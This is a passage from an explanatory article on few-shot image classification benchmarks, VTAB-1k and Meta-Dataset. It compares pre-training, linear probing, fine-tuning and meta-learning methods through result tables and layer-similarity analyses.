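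By this measure, a typical episode has about a third as many labelled images as a VTAB-1k task, but often more labelled images per class than VTAB tasks with many classes, such as Sun397.

Some researchers also test on much smaller episodes, with five classes and one labelled image of each. Xu and colleagues did this with their own method, which trains a new classifier on the outputs of a frozen network. Using a standard network pre-trained on ImageNet labels, the method averaged 78.3% on ordinary Meta-Dataset episodes and 60.6% on the smaller ones. Having fewer classes should have made the smaller episodes easier, so having fewer labelled images must have lowered the score by more than the 17.7-point difference.

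### From 600 episodes to a rank

For each dataset, researchers run at least 600 test episodes and report the average accuracy with a 95% confidence interval. The interval is typically about one percentage point either way and reflects the variation between episodes. The model must not carry anything over from one episode to another, and Requeima and colleagues add that it is not told which dataset an episode comes from. *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (2025) still reports 600 episodes per dataset with 95% intervals. The project's code page has a warning to shuffle the Traffic Signs images, because an error in the code had affected some results.

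Triantafillou and colleagues rank the methods on each dataset and average each method's ranks into a single score, where lower is better. Methods tie if their accuracies do not differ significantly at the 95% level, and each tied method receives the average of the places they occupy. On the ImageNet episodes in the original study, for example, two methods trained on ImageNet alone scored 50.5% and 49.5%. They tied for first and second place, so each received rank 1.5. The next three scored between 45.0% and 45.8% and tied for third to fifth, so each received rank 4.

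Ranks stop a dataset with widely spread scores from dominating the result, but they also mean that a lead of 20 points can count for no more than a lead of two. A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are in the table. In the original ImageNet-only comparison of seven methods, prototypical networks had an average rank of 2.65 and narrowly beat fine-tuning, at 2.9. On the project's later leaderboard of 15 methods, the same two sets of accuracies give 9.75 for prototypical networks and 9.45 for fine-tuning, which reverses the order. On Aircraft, for example, fine-tuning led prototypical networks by 68.7% to 53.1%, and several of the newer methods scored between them, which widened the gap in rank from three places to five and a half.

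Triantafillou and colleagues also ask for two plots beside the main table. One shows how accuracy changes with the number of classes in an episode. The other shows how precision for a class (the share of images given that label that belong to the class) changes with its number of support images. They want both plots because nobody can know in advance how many classes or examples a real problem will have, and methods differ in which numbers they handle well. In their study, prototypical networks were among the best methods with very few examples but gained less from additional ones than fine-tuning did.

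### How the design differs from VTAB's

The most important difference between VTAB and Meta-Dataset is what a model may train on before the test. VTAB bans pre-training on any part of its test datasets, whereas most of Meta-Dataset's test datasets also supply training classes, as Zhai and colleagues pointed out. A model trained on all the datasets has seen 994 species of fungi before it has to learn some of the 200 test species. It has already learned what the photographs look like and which parts of a mushroom vary between species, so a good score on Fungi is weak evidence that it could adapt to an unfamiliar kind of image. Training on ImageNet alone removes most of this advantage, but the model still benefits from having seen similar classes in ImageNet.

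Meta-Dataset's Textures and VGG Flower are also VTAB tasks, under the names DTD and Flowers102, so a model trained on all of Meta-Dataset's training classes breaks VTAB's rule. When *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* combined the two benchmarks in 2021, it removed VGG Flower from Meta-Dataset and DTD from VTAB, and used ImageNet only for training.

| | VTAB-1k | Meta-Dataset |
|---|---|---|
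| May a test dataset also supply training images? | No | Yes, from other classes: eight of the ten do when training uses all datasets, and one when it uses ImageNet only |
| Test tasks | 19 fixed tasks | At least 600 random episodes from each of ten datasets |
| What the tasks ask | Kinds of things, and also counts, positions, angles and distances | Kinds of things only |
| Classes per task | 2 to 397 | 5 to 50 |
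| Labelled images per task | 1,000 | At most 500, unevenly divided |
| Test images per task | The dataset's whole test set | At most ten per class |
| Separate tasks for choosing settings | None | Episodes from 598 validation classes |
| Main score | Average accuracy | Average rank |

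## How much of a score comes from pre-training and how much from adapting to the task?

VTAB and Meta-Dataset each score a pre-trained network and its adaptation procedure together. Two comparisons help separate their contributions. Training the same network from random weights gives the score without pre-training, and training a linear probe on the frozen pre-trained network gives the score with very little adaptation. The 2019 VTAB study made both comparisons on all 19 tasks. Its networks are now outdated, but newer ones show much of the same pattern of results.

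### Eighteen ways to prepare a network

Zhai and colleagues compared 18 methods. Seventeen pre-trained a network on ImageNet photographs, and the other started from random weights. Nearly all used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. Because the network design, the photographs and the search for settings were roughly the same across methods, differences in score come mainly from the kind of pre-training.

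In supervised pre-training, the network learns to predict ImageNet's human-made labels. Self-supervised methods instead use labels that a program can generate from the picture. In the rotation method, the program rotates a photograph by a multiple of 90 degrees and the network predicts the rotation. The exemplar method trains the network to match altered copies of the same photograph. Two patch-based methods cut photographs into pieces and train the network to predict how they fit together. The generative models learn to produce pictures or to rebuild them from a compressed code.

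| Pre-training on ImageNet | VTAB-1k score |
|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 42.1% |
| Generative: four autoencoders | 31.9% to 37.5% |
| Generative: two GAN discriminators | 35.3% and 44.0% |
| Generative: BigBiGAN encoder | 59.1% |
| Self-supervised: two patch-based methods | 50.8% and 51.1% |
| Self-supervised: exemplar | 57.5% |
| Self-supervised: rotation | 59.6% |
| 10% of the labels | 61.6% |
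| 10% of the labels plus rotation | 64.8% |
| All labels | 65.6% |
| All labels plus exemplar | 67.0% |
| All labels plus rotation | 67.5% |

Pre-training with labels gave the best results, but training the network to predict image rotations could replace most of the benefit of extra labels. Using all the labels instead of a tenth of them added 4.0 points, and adding rotation prediction to the tenth recovered 3.2 of those points without any new labels. Rotation prediction still added 1.9 points when the network was trained with all the labels.

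Five of the seven generative models, which had been pre-trained on over a million photographs, did worse than a model with no pre-training at all. Part of this looks like a failure of fine-tuning. One of the GAN discriminators (the half of an image generator that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones) scored 2.1% on textures, 12.7% on counting and 6.2% on the position of a shape, about the same as random guessing. The same discriminator averaged 42.5% with its weights frozen and 35.3% after fine-tuning, so it had learned something that fine-tuning destroyed or failed to use. The generative models also used smaller pictures than the others, 128 pixels across instead of 224.

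### What pre-training adds, group by group

For the main comparison, Zhai and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings per task. They then tested from-scratch training and the three best methods again with a much larger search of 100 random combinations per task. The larger search gives a fairer estimate of what pre-training adds, because a badly tuned from-scratch network makes pre-training look better than it is. Averaging the task scores within each group gives these results for 1,000 labelled images:

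| Group | From scratch | Pre-trained on all labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (7 tasks) | 49.3% | 71.4% | 22.1 |
| Specialized (4 tasks) | 75.4% | 84.3% | 8.9 |
| Structured (8 tasks) | 59.8% | 64.6% | 4.8 |
| All 19 tasks | 59.2% | 71.2% | 12.0 |

The natural group has 37% of the tasks but accounts for about two thirds of the overall gain. The pets task gained most, at 42.4 points, unsurprisingly given how many dog breeds ImageNet contains. The house numbers task gained only 4.5 points, although its images also come from ordinary photographs.

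The average gain on structured tasks is small largely because of one task, judging the height of the camera above a toy, on which the from-scratch network scored 79.1% and the pre-trained one 57.8%. Without that task, the average structured gain would be 8.6 points, about the same as for the specialized group. The effect of pre-training also varied widely among the other structured tasks. It made almost no difference to finding the position of a shape or the distance to the nearest object in a computer-drawn scene, but it added 12.8 points on counting and 16.9 on the maze pictures of DMLab.

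Tuning also matters a good deal. The larger search raised the from-scratch score by 17.1 points and the pre-trained score by only 5.6, which halved the apparent gain from pre-training from 23.5 points to 12.0. The natural group's share of that gain hardly changed (it was 72% with the small search), so the finding that pre-training helps most on natural tasks is more secure than any figure for how much it helps.

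Extra labels improved scores on the structured tasks far more than pre-training did. The network trained from scratch on each task's full training set averaged 91.5% on them, compared with 64.6% for the pre-trained network with 1,000 labels. With full training sets, pre-training added 10.0 points on natural tasks but only 2.5 on structured tasks. Most of that 2.5-point gain came from KITTI-distance, which has by far the smallest training set of the eight structured tasks. Zhai and colleagues concluded that collecting more labelled data for specialized and structured tasks worked better than any pre-training they had tried.

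### Why features for naming objects may lose position and count

An ImageNet label doesn't depend on where the object appears in the picture, so training on ImageNet encourages a network to produce similar features for every position. Randomly cropping and flipping the training photographs, as is usual, strengthens this tendency. ResNet-50 also averages its last layer's features over the whole picture, which weakens any remaining information about position.

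A short formula shows why this limits a linear probe. Let $f(x)$ be the list of features that the frozen network computes from picture $x$. For each class $c$ the probe learns a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it predicts

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \big(w_c^\top f(x) + b_c\big).$$

If two pictures have the same features, $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$, the probe must give them the same answer, whatever weights it learns. Real features are rarely identical, but if position changes them only slightly, 1,000 examples may not be enough for the probe to learn to use the difference. Fine-tuning also changes $f$. The early layers still process each part of the picture separately, so training can change the later layers to preserve information about position.

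The frozen networks in the 2019 study provide a rough test of this explanation. An autoencoder has to rebuild the whole picture from its code, so it can't afford to discard where things are. It has no particular need to keep what distinguishes one breed from another. One of the four autoencoders, the VAE, compares with the network trained on labels as follows:

| Task, with frozen features | VAE | Trained on ImageNet labels |
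|---|---|---|
| Breed of pet | 7.7% | 87.7% |
| Horizontal position of a shape | 61.0% | 42.7% |
| Distance to the nearest object | 51.4% | 38.2% |
| Number of objects | 27.0% | 40.7% |
| Horizontal angle of a toy | 17.8% | 20.4% |

The position and distance scores fit the explanation well. The counting score does not, because the network trained on labels did better on counting, even though an ImageNet label also stays the same whether the image shows one mushroom or three. There is, however, other evidence that label training leaves out information about number. After fine-tuning with the larger search, the network trained on labels alone scored 78.8% on counting, and adding rotation or exemplar training raised the score to about 96%.

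Zhai and colleagues report that self-supervised networks did slightly better than supervised ones on structured tasks. In their main results, this holds only for the methods that use whole images. Rotation averaged 55.5% and exemplar 54.8%, compared with 51.1% for supervised training, but the patch-based methods averaged only 44.8% and 46.4%. On natural tasks, rotation did much worse than supervised training, averaging 53.3% compared with 72.6%.

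### Frozen features and fine-tuning

On the supervised ResNet-50, fine-tuning scores about eight points higher than a linear probe. The averages for each group, all from the small search, show which groups account for this lead.

| Group | From scratch | Frozen, linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 26.9% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| Specialized | 65.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Structured | 43.6% | 38.6% | 51.1% |

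On natural tasks, frozen features provide most of the final score, and most of the gain from fine-tuning comes from the house-number task. Accuracy on that task rose from 50.5% to 86.3%, while the average for the other six rose only from 68.9% to 70.3%. Features learned from ImageNet's animals and objects apparently need little change to classify flowers or textures, but ImageNet has no classes for digits.

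On the structured tasks, frozen features did worse than training from scratch, but fine-tuning from the same pre-trained weights did better than either. A score is therefore not a simple sum of a pre-training part and an adaptation part. Pre-training gave the network a good starting point even though its features were of little use without fine-tuning. The frozen network's deficit comes entirely from one task, predicting a shape's position, where it scored 42.7% and the from-scratch network scored 87.9%. On the other seven tasks the two were about level.

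Newer networks show the same division. *Visual Prompt-Agnostic Evolution* (2026) reports results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits the picture into patches and lets them exchange information layer by layer. Full fine-tuning raised its average on VTAB-1k's natural tasks from 68.9% to 75.9%, but the gain came from recognising house numbers, where accuracy rose from 36.6% to 87.4%. Without that task, the frozen network would be slightly ahead, by 74.3% to 74.0%. Fine-tuning cut accuracy on Sun397, which has only two or three labelled images per class, from 51.0% to 38.8%. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), it lowered the score on textures from 65.7% to 61.9% but raised the score on estimating the distance to the nearest vehicle from 64.6% to 77.9%.

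With stronger pre-training, some tasks still gain much more from fine-tuning than others. *Task Matrices* (2025) tested a version of DINOv3, a self-supervised network that Meta released in 2025, outside the VTAB protocol. Fine-tuning raised its score from 83.5% to 84.5% on textures, from 66.9% to 97% on house numbers, and from 85.7% to 98.9% on German road signs, one of Meta-Dataset's two held-out datasets.

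A network may score low under a probe even when its features contain the needed information, because the probe can only use a weighted sum of them. In the 2019 study, the network pre-trained on a tenth of the labels plus rotation was 0.8 points behind the fully supervised one after fine-tuning, but 4.5 points behind under the probe. Its features were nearly as useful as a starting point for fine-tuning, but less useful to the probe.

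A more flexible probe can recover much of what a linear probe misses. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* also tested attentive probes, which keep the network frozen but train a small extra block that selects which patches to use. With MAE, a network pre-trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, the structured average was 42.2% under a linear probe and 58.7% under an attentive one. For a variant called CrossMAE, it rose from 45.7% to 61.8%. Much of the spatial information was therefore present in the frozen patch features. But an attentive probe also learns more from the 1,000 labels than a linear one does, so some of the improvement comes from adapting to the task.

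### What changes inside a model that adapts?

Accuracy shows whether adaptation helped, but not what it changed. In meta-learning, the debate about what adaptation changes began with MAML. Raghu and colleagues distinguished rapid learning, in which the features change substantially for each task, from feature reuse, in which they hardly change. When they froze every layer except the last, MAML kept nearly all of its accuracy on mini-ImageNet.

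Raghu and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of MAML. The first, which adapts only the last layer to each episode during both training and testing, scored 61.5% on 5-way 5-shot episodes, compared with 63.1% for ordinary MAML. The second removes that layer at test time and changes no weights. It labels a query image by comparing its features with those of the support images, giving the most similar ones the most influence, and scored 62.2%.

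A network with random weights scored 43.2% under the same comparison procedure, more than twice the 20% expected from guessing. On this benchmark, meta-training thus accounted for 19 points, while adapting the weights to each episode, as MAML does, added about one.

The same paper used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare each layer's features for the same pictures before and after adaptation. CCA finds weighted combinations of the old and new features that rise and fall together, and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. The earlier layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5, and this pattern was already there early in training.

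Raghu and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), and found the same pattern. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the features before and after adaptation, with one row per picture and one column per feature, each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The common linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if pictures keep the same pattern of similarity to one another, and it falls as that pattern changes.

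A high CCA similarity score is imperfect evidence of feature reuse, because CCA ignores any reversible linear transformation of the features. If adaptation greatly stretched the one feature that separates two of the mycologist's mushrooms, CCA would stay at 1, but a method that assigns each photograph to the nearest prototype could give different answers. The freezing experiment is more convincing because it prevents a possible change and measures the accuracy without it.

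Even so, freezing the features shows only that this network did not need to change them for these tasks. Omniglot and mini-ImageNet each draw their training and test tasks from a single dataset, where features learned in training are most likely to fit the test tasks. Raghu and colleagues suggested using Meta-Dataset to look for a greater reliance on rapid learning.

*Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a version of MAML that adapts the earlier layers and leaves the last one fixed. When the test dataset differed from the training dataset, BOIL did better than both MAML and a version that adapts only the last layer. So although MAML may work by reusing features, that may not be the best approach.

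Researchers have also repeated the layer measurements after training MAML jointly on classifying images, outlining objects pixel by pixel, and locating points such as body joints. The last layers still changed most, but the earlier layers also changed considerably, by amounts that varied with the kind of task. The researchers attributed this to the greater variety of tasks and images.

### Small weight changes, larger feature changes

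Raghu and colleagues applied MAML to a small network of five layers, but most people now fine-tune large pre-trained ones. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, examined what full fine-tuning does to such a network when each class has at most ten labelled images. For each of the network's 12 blocks they measured the size of the weight change,

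$$\lVert \Delta W\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \big(W^{\text{adapted}}_{ij} - W^{\text{initial}}_{ij}\big)^2}.$$

Full fine-tuning typically produced changes between 0.01 and 0.07. LoRA, a parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) method that freezes the original weights and adds to them the product of two small trained matrices, produced much larger changes, between 0.4 and 1.0. With both methods, the late blocks changed more than the early ones.

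In the last few blocks, CKA was lower after full fine-tuning than after LoRA, so full fine-tuning had altered the features more despite changing the weights less. Luo and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as many tiny adjustments, spread through the whole network, that together reshape its late features. The distance the weights move can therefore be a misleading measure of adaptation. A large change may do almost nothing if it is in a direction that the images rarely use, while a small one in the right direction can have a large effect, especially when later layers build on it.

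Their explanation of why full fine-tuning works is less well supported. They argue that small changes keep the network close to its pre-trained state, which prevents it from overfitting a few images, whereas LoRA's larger changes may move it to a region where it generalises worse. But they did not measure the properties of those regions, and their own accuracy results do not show the advantage they are trying to explain. With CLIP's image encoder, full fine-tuning averaged 81.0% and LoRA 81.2%. In a paired test on 6,000 episodes, full fine-tuning averaged 76.8% and LoRA 77.7%.

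The larger change in late features therefore brought no visible gain in accuracy. Some of the change may have been useful and some may have fitted incidental details of the support images, but CKA can't distinguish the two. That would take an intervention, as when Raghu and colleagues froze layers. For example, one could restore the original late blocks after fine-tuning and measure any loss in accuracy.

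Luo and colleagues' results also show roughly how much pre-training and adaptation each matter in current practice. With full fine-tuning throughout, changing the pre-trained network moved the average from 68.9% to 85.3%. For one fixed network, the average rose only from 77.2% with a linear probe to 82.3% with the best alternative adaptation method. However, all ten of their datasets involve identifying kinds of things, and the VTAB results suggest that adaptation would matter more if some involved judging positions or distances.

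### Have newer models closed the gap on structured tasks?

Frozen features have improved much more on natural tasks than on structured ones. The next table compares the 2019 ResNet-50 with later networks, all using linear probes trained on 1,000 labels. The structured score for ViT-B/16 comes from *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning* (2025), and the last four rows come from *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, which introduced the Bootleg network. DINOv2 is the 2023 predecessor of DINOv3, and Franca is a self-supervised network from 2025.

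| Frozen network | Natural | Specialized | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels (2019 study) | 66.2% | 77.8% | 38.6% |
| ViT-B/16, labels of a larger ImageNet | 68.9% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| MAE, large version | 60.1% | 80.2% | 45.4% |
| DINOv2, large version | 75.5% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| Franca, large version | 71.2% | 82.2% | 38.9% |
| Bootleg, large version (2026) | 64.9% | 81.9% | 41.5% |

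The probes differ somewhat between studies, so gaps of a point or two mean little. DINOv2 beats the old ResNet-50 by nine points on natural tasks and four on structured ones. On structured tasks, Franca matches ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16 trails it by nearly 12 points. ViT-B/16 scored 12.5% at identifying the position of a shape, where guessing gives about 6%, and full fine-tuning raised that to 57.5%. MAE, which learns to rebuild pictures, has the best structured score in the table and the worst natural one. This roughly fits the 2019 contrast between the VAE and label training.

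Adaptation still makes a large difference. *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the main network frozen and learns both extra inputs, called prompts, and how each layer combines them with the image. The method scored 82.9% on natural tasks, 85.6% on specialized tasks and 62.6% on structured tasks. The structured score was nearly 2.8 points above LoRA, the best earlier method in the paper's comparison, and about the same as the attentive probe on CrossMAE.

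This structured average was also lower than the best one from 2019, when a ResNet-50 pre-trained with all labels plus the exemplar method reached 67.5% on structured tasks and 71.7% on natural tasks after the search over 100 combinations of settings. The comparison is uneven, because that search could use images up to 384 pixels across and fine-tuned every weight. But it does show that natural scores rose by about 11 points between the two results without any gain on structured tasks. Structured scores still have room to rise, since a network trained from scratch averages over 90% on these tasks when it has all their labels.

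High averages for the newest networks can hide this gap if the tests leave out structured tasks. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that linear probes on its largest network, which has seven billion parameters, average 93.0% over 12 datasets of objects, scenes and textures. These include six of VTAB's seven natural tasks. The missing one is house numbers, the task on which frozen features do worst relative to fine-tuning, and none of the 12 requires predicting a count, an angle or a distance.

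Two results from 2026 suggest that spatial information is the main thing adaptation has to change. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) adds information about which patches are near each other to vision transformers. After fine-tuning on VTAB-1k, this raised the overall average by up to 1.9 points, with the largest gains on structured tasks. The prompt-fusion method, which searches for the best way to combine prompts with the picture, often chose simple addition or joining for natural tasks, which leaves the pre-trained features largely intact. For structured tasks, it chose a more elaborate operation in the deeper layers that lets the network select information based on the picture's content.

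## Does meta-learning beat ordinary fine-tuning?

Meta-learning prepares a network for new small tasks by training it on thousands of others, whereas fine-tuning applies the same general procedure to a task of any size. Meta-learning had a slight advantage in the first study of Meta-Dataset, whose tasks are small, but in later comparisons fine-tuning has usually done as well or better. Fine-tuning's lead is largest on tasks unlike those the meta-learner trained on.

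### How three meta-learners classify an episode

If $S_c$ contains the $k_c$ support images of class $c$, and $f(x)$ is the list of features that a prototypical network computes from image $x$, the prototype of class $c$ is the average

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{k_c}\sum_{x \in S_c} f(x).$$

The network then turns distances into probabilities. The probability that query image $x$ belongs to class $c$ is

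$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(x)-\mu_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert f(x)-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}}.$$

Suppose the mycologist's network computed only two features, and two species had the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 2). A query photograph with features (1, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from the first prototype and 2 from the second. The first species therefore gets a probability of $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-2})$, or 73%.

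Multiplying out the square gives

$$-\lVert f(x)-\mu_c\rVert^2 = 2\mu_c^\top f(x) - \lVert \mu_c\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x)\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The other two terms form a linear layer with weights $w_c = 2\mu_c$ and constants $b_c = -\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$. In the example, this layer assigns scores of 1 and 0 to the two species, which lead to the same 73%.

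A prototypical network is a linear classifier on frozen features, like a linear probe, but its weights come from the class averages instead of training. This makes it hard to overfit when each class has only one or two images. It also limits the benefit of more images, because the boundary between two classes always lies halfway between their averages.

MAML normally learns starting values for all its weights. On Meta-Dataset it can't do this for the output layer, because the number of classes changes from episode to episode, so Triantafillou and colleagues set that layer's weights to zero at the start of each episode. The first adaptation step can then change only the output layer, since no error signal passes back through zero weights to the features. They also used a first-order version of MAML, which ignores some of the ways the starting weights affect the adapted ones, because the full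 version often ran out of memory.

Meta-Dataset also introduces Proto-MAML, which combines prototypical networks with MAML. It initialises the output layer from each class prototype $\mu_c$, using weights $2\mu_c$ and bias $-\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, then takes MAML's training steps on the whole network. Before the first step, it classifies exactly as a prototypical network would, and the steps can then change both the features and the class boundaries.

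### The first results

Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven methods. Fine-tuning and nearest neighbour started from a network trained as an ordinary classifier, and the other five trained on episodes. Lower ranks are better.

| Method | How it labels a query image | Average rank, ImageNet training | Average rank, training on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-MAML | Prototype layer, adjusted by training steps | 1.85 | 1.5 |
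| Prototypical network | Nearest class average | 2.65 | 2.85 |
| Fine-tuning | New output layer trained on the support set, with or without the other weights | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| MAML | Output layer and features after a few training steps | 3.7 | 4.25 |
| Matching network | Vote of the support images, weighted by similarity | 4.65 | 4.95 |
| Nearest neighbour | Label of the most similar support image | 5.7 | 5.05 |
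| Relation network | Learned comparison with each class average | 6.55 | 5.8 |

Proto-MAML did best in both settings, but after training on ImageNet alone its mean accuracy over the ten datasets was 57.5%, only half a point above fine-tuning. It was more accurate than fine-tuning on birds (68.7% against 57.3%) and common objects (43.7% against 34.9%), but less accurate on aircraft (56.0% against 68.7%) and traffic signs (48.8% against 66.8%).

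Training on more datasets helped Proto-MAML on those datasets but did little for new ones. When it trained on all but the two reserved for testing, its lead over fine-tuning in mean accuracy grew to 4.7 points. About two thirds of that lead came from Omniglot and Quick Draw, which now supplied training classes. It still trailed fine-tuning by 14 points on traffic signs, one of the reserved datasets. Its score there rose by 3.6 points with the extra training data, but its score on common objects, the other reserved dataset, fell by two.

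### Does training on episodes matter?

A meta-learner differs from fine-tuning in that it trains on episodes and has its own rule for labelling the query images. To separate the effects of these two differences, Triantafillou and colleagues ran a control in which they trained a network as an ordinary classifier over all the training classes, then tested it with the labelling rule of a prototypical network, a matching network or Proto-MAML. The control is possible for these three methods because they learn only the features, whereas a relation network also has a comparison module that needs episodes to train on.

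Episodic training on ImageNet alone usually gave a small advantage over the control. The advantage often disappeared when models were trained on all datasets, and episodic training sometimes lowered accuracy. Most of these methods' performance therefore came from good features, which ordinary training can supply, and a sensible labelling rule.

Each meta-learner could also start from the weights of a classifier trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. This often helped, and it helped MAML most. Scores rose on photographs of birds, fungi and other natural subjects, but tended to fall on Omniglot, Quick Draw and, surprisingly, aircraft.

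Later work has reached similar conclusions on other benchmarks. The literature review in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary supervised training can match or beat episodic training in some settings, particularly as the number of training classes grows.

### Three later designs

*A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest comparison of meta-learning and fine-tuning. SUR and CrossTransformers were the leading methods on Meta-Dataset at the time.

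SUR trains a separate network on each training dataset, using ordinary classification. For a new episode, it joins the features from every network into one list. It then fits a weight between 0 and 1 for each network's features, so that the support images lie close to their own class averages. For an episode of sketches, the network trained on Quick Draw would get a high weight. SUR can only reweight features that its networks have already learned.

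CrossTransformers keeps separate features for each part of an image instead of averaging them over the whole image. For each part of the query image, it builds a prototype from similar parts of a class's support images, then compares the two. It also trains on extra episodes in which altered copies of the same image form a class, which discourages the network from keeping only the features that separate ImageNet's labels. With a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, it averaged 74.3% on the ten datasets, compared with 60.4% for a prototypical network of the same size, according to figures collected by Li and colleagues. Some of that gain may come from the extra episodes and from stronger alteration of the training images.

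Li and colleagues' small added layers, called task-specific adapters (TSA), move back towards fine-tuning. Each is a matrix $A_l$ alongside one of the frozen network's convolutional layers $f_l$, so that the layer's output for input $h$ becomes

$$f_l(h) + A_l h.$$

The matrix mixes the features at each position in the image. TSA fits these matrices, and one more that transforms the final features, in 40 steps on the support set, without using anything learned about them from earlier episodes. It then assigns each query image to the class whose average features are nearest.

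Li and colleagues also tested the meta-learning alternative, in which a second network looks at the support set and predicts the adapter weights. That second network learns its job from training episodes. Averaging their results for the same frozen network and the same nearest-average rule gives this comparison:

| What changes for each episode | Eight training datasets | Five new datasets |
|---|---|---|
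| Nothing | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Simple adapters, predicted by a meta-trained network | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| The same simple adapters, fitted on the support set | 79.6% | 75.4% |
| All of the network's weights, by fine-tuning | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Full TSA | 80.4% | 78.1% |

The second and third rows are the closest to a direct comparison of meta-learning and fine-tuning. They use adapters of the same form but get the adapter weights from different sources. This made almost no difference on familiar datasets. On new datasets, fitting the weights directly was 11 points better, or six with traffic signs left out. The second network seems to have learned adjustments that suited its training datasets but not new ones.

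Fine-tuning every weight raised accuracy on traffic signs from 49.8% to 86.1% but cut it on fungi from 66.2% to 57.6%. TSA avoided most of that trade-off, scoring 82.8% on traffic signs and 66.3% on fungi. However, its advantage depends on having enough labelled images. On the new datasets, it led the group's earlier method by 7.5 points, but by only one point in 5-way 1-shot episodes.

### Putting both approaches on one benchmark

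Until 2021, researchers in transfer learning mostly reported VTAB scores, and those in meta-learning mostly reported Meta-Dataset scores. Dumoulin and colleagues combined the two benchmarks into VTAB+MD. To avoid overlaps, they kept the flowers dataset only in the VTAB half and the textures dataset only in the Meta-Dataset half. They also used ImageNet only for training, so that researchers could enter ordinary pre-trained networks. VTAB has no validation tasks, so researchers would choose settings using Meta-Dataset's validation episodes.

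The combined benchmark has eight test datasets in MD-v2 and 18 tasks in VTAB-v2. Each half is scored by average accuracy rather than by rank. Meta-learners treat each VTAB task as one large episode.

The rules allow three kinds of training data: all of ImageNet's training images, the training classes of the six other MD-v2 datasets that have them, and any outside dataset that shares no images with the tests. Outside datasets may share classes with the tests, as in VTAB itself. Results are split into two tracks, one for models trained only on ImageNet and one for models trained on any of the allowed data.

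The main transfer-learning method in the study was Big Transfer (BiT), a family of networks pre-trained on labelled images in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on each task. The largest version tested had 101 layers, each three times the usual width. The next table shows the ImageNet-only results from *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark*, an earlier version of the study.

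| Method | Network | Image width in pixels | MD-v2 | VTAB-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | ResNet-101, triple width | 224 | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| BiT | ResNet-50 | 224 | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| BiT | ResNet-18 | 224 | 71.5% | 64.3% |
| BiT | ResNet-18 | 126 | 68.0% | 62.9% |
| Meta-Dataset's fine-tuning baseline | ResNet-18 | 126 | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| CrossTransformers | ResNet-34 | 224 | 71.6% | 50.5% |
| Proto-MAML | ResNet-18 | 126 | 57.1% | 46.3% |
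| Prototypical network | ResNet-18 | 126 | 53.8% | 42.0% |

The largest BiT network beat CrossTransformers by 3.5 points on MD-v2 and by 17.6 on VTAB-v2. Pre-training on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million labelled images, raised BiT's scores to 79.4% on MD-v2 and 70.6% on VTAB-v2. SUR, trained on data from all the permitted Meta-Dataset sources, scored 71.0% and 42.9%.

Meta-learners did worst on VTAB's structured tasks. CrossTransformers scored 23.2% at finding the position of a shape, while the old fine-tuning baseline scored 83.8% with a smaller network and smaller images. This may be partly because CrossTransformers matches similar parts of two pictures wherever they appear, so it treats a shape on the left much like the same shape on the right. On VTAB's natural tasks, CrossTransformers beat the baseline by 61.1% to 52.8%.

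Extra training data didn't help meta-learners with unfamiliar tasks. When Proto-MAML trained on all the Meta-Dataset sources instead of ImageNet alone, its MD-v2 score rose by 7.2 points, but its VTAB-v2 score fell by 1.4. Within MD-v2, the gains were on datasets that supplied training classes, such as Omniglot and aircraft, but scores on traffic signs and common objects fell by about four points each.

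### Where a bigger network didn't help

Making BiT larger barely improved its scores on Omniglot's characters and Quick Draw's sketches. When trained on ImageNet, the smallest BiT network scored 71.9% on Omniglot and 64.8% on Quick Draw, while the largest scored 72.4% and 65.1%. CrossTransformers, trained on the same photographs, scored 84.6% and 73.3%.

Pre-training on JFT narrowed the gap, but BiT still trailed CrossTransformers by eight points on Omniglot. SUR scored highest, with 92.8% on Omniglot and 81.7% on Quick Draw, but this is weaker evidence for its method because two of its networks had trained on other characters and sketches from these datasets. CrossTransformers had not trained on either dataset, so its lead over BiT suggests that matching images part by part suits line drawings.

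The evidence is weak for Dumoulin and colleagues' claim that larger models did worse on Omniglot. The clearest drop is from 72.7% with a ResNet-18 to 68.0% with a ResNet-50, but each figure has a margin of error of nearly five points either way because they ran only 60 episodes per dataset for BiT.

### Algorithm or size?

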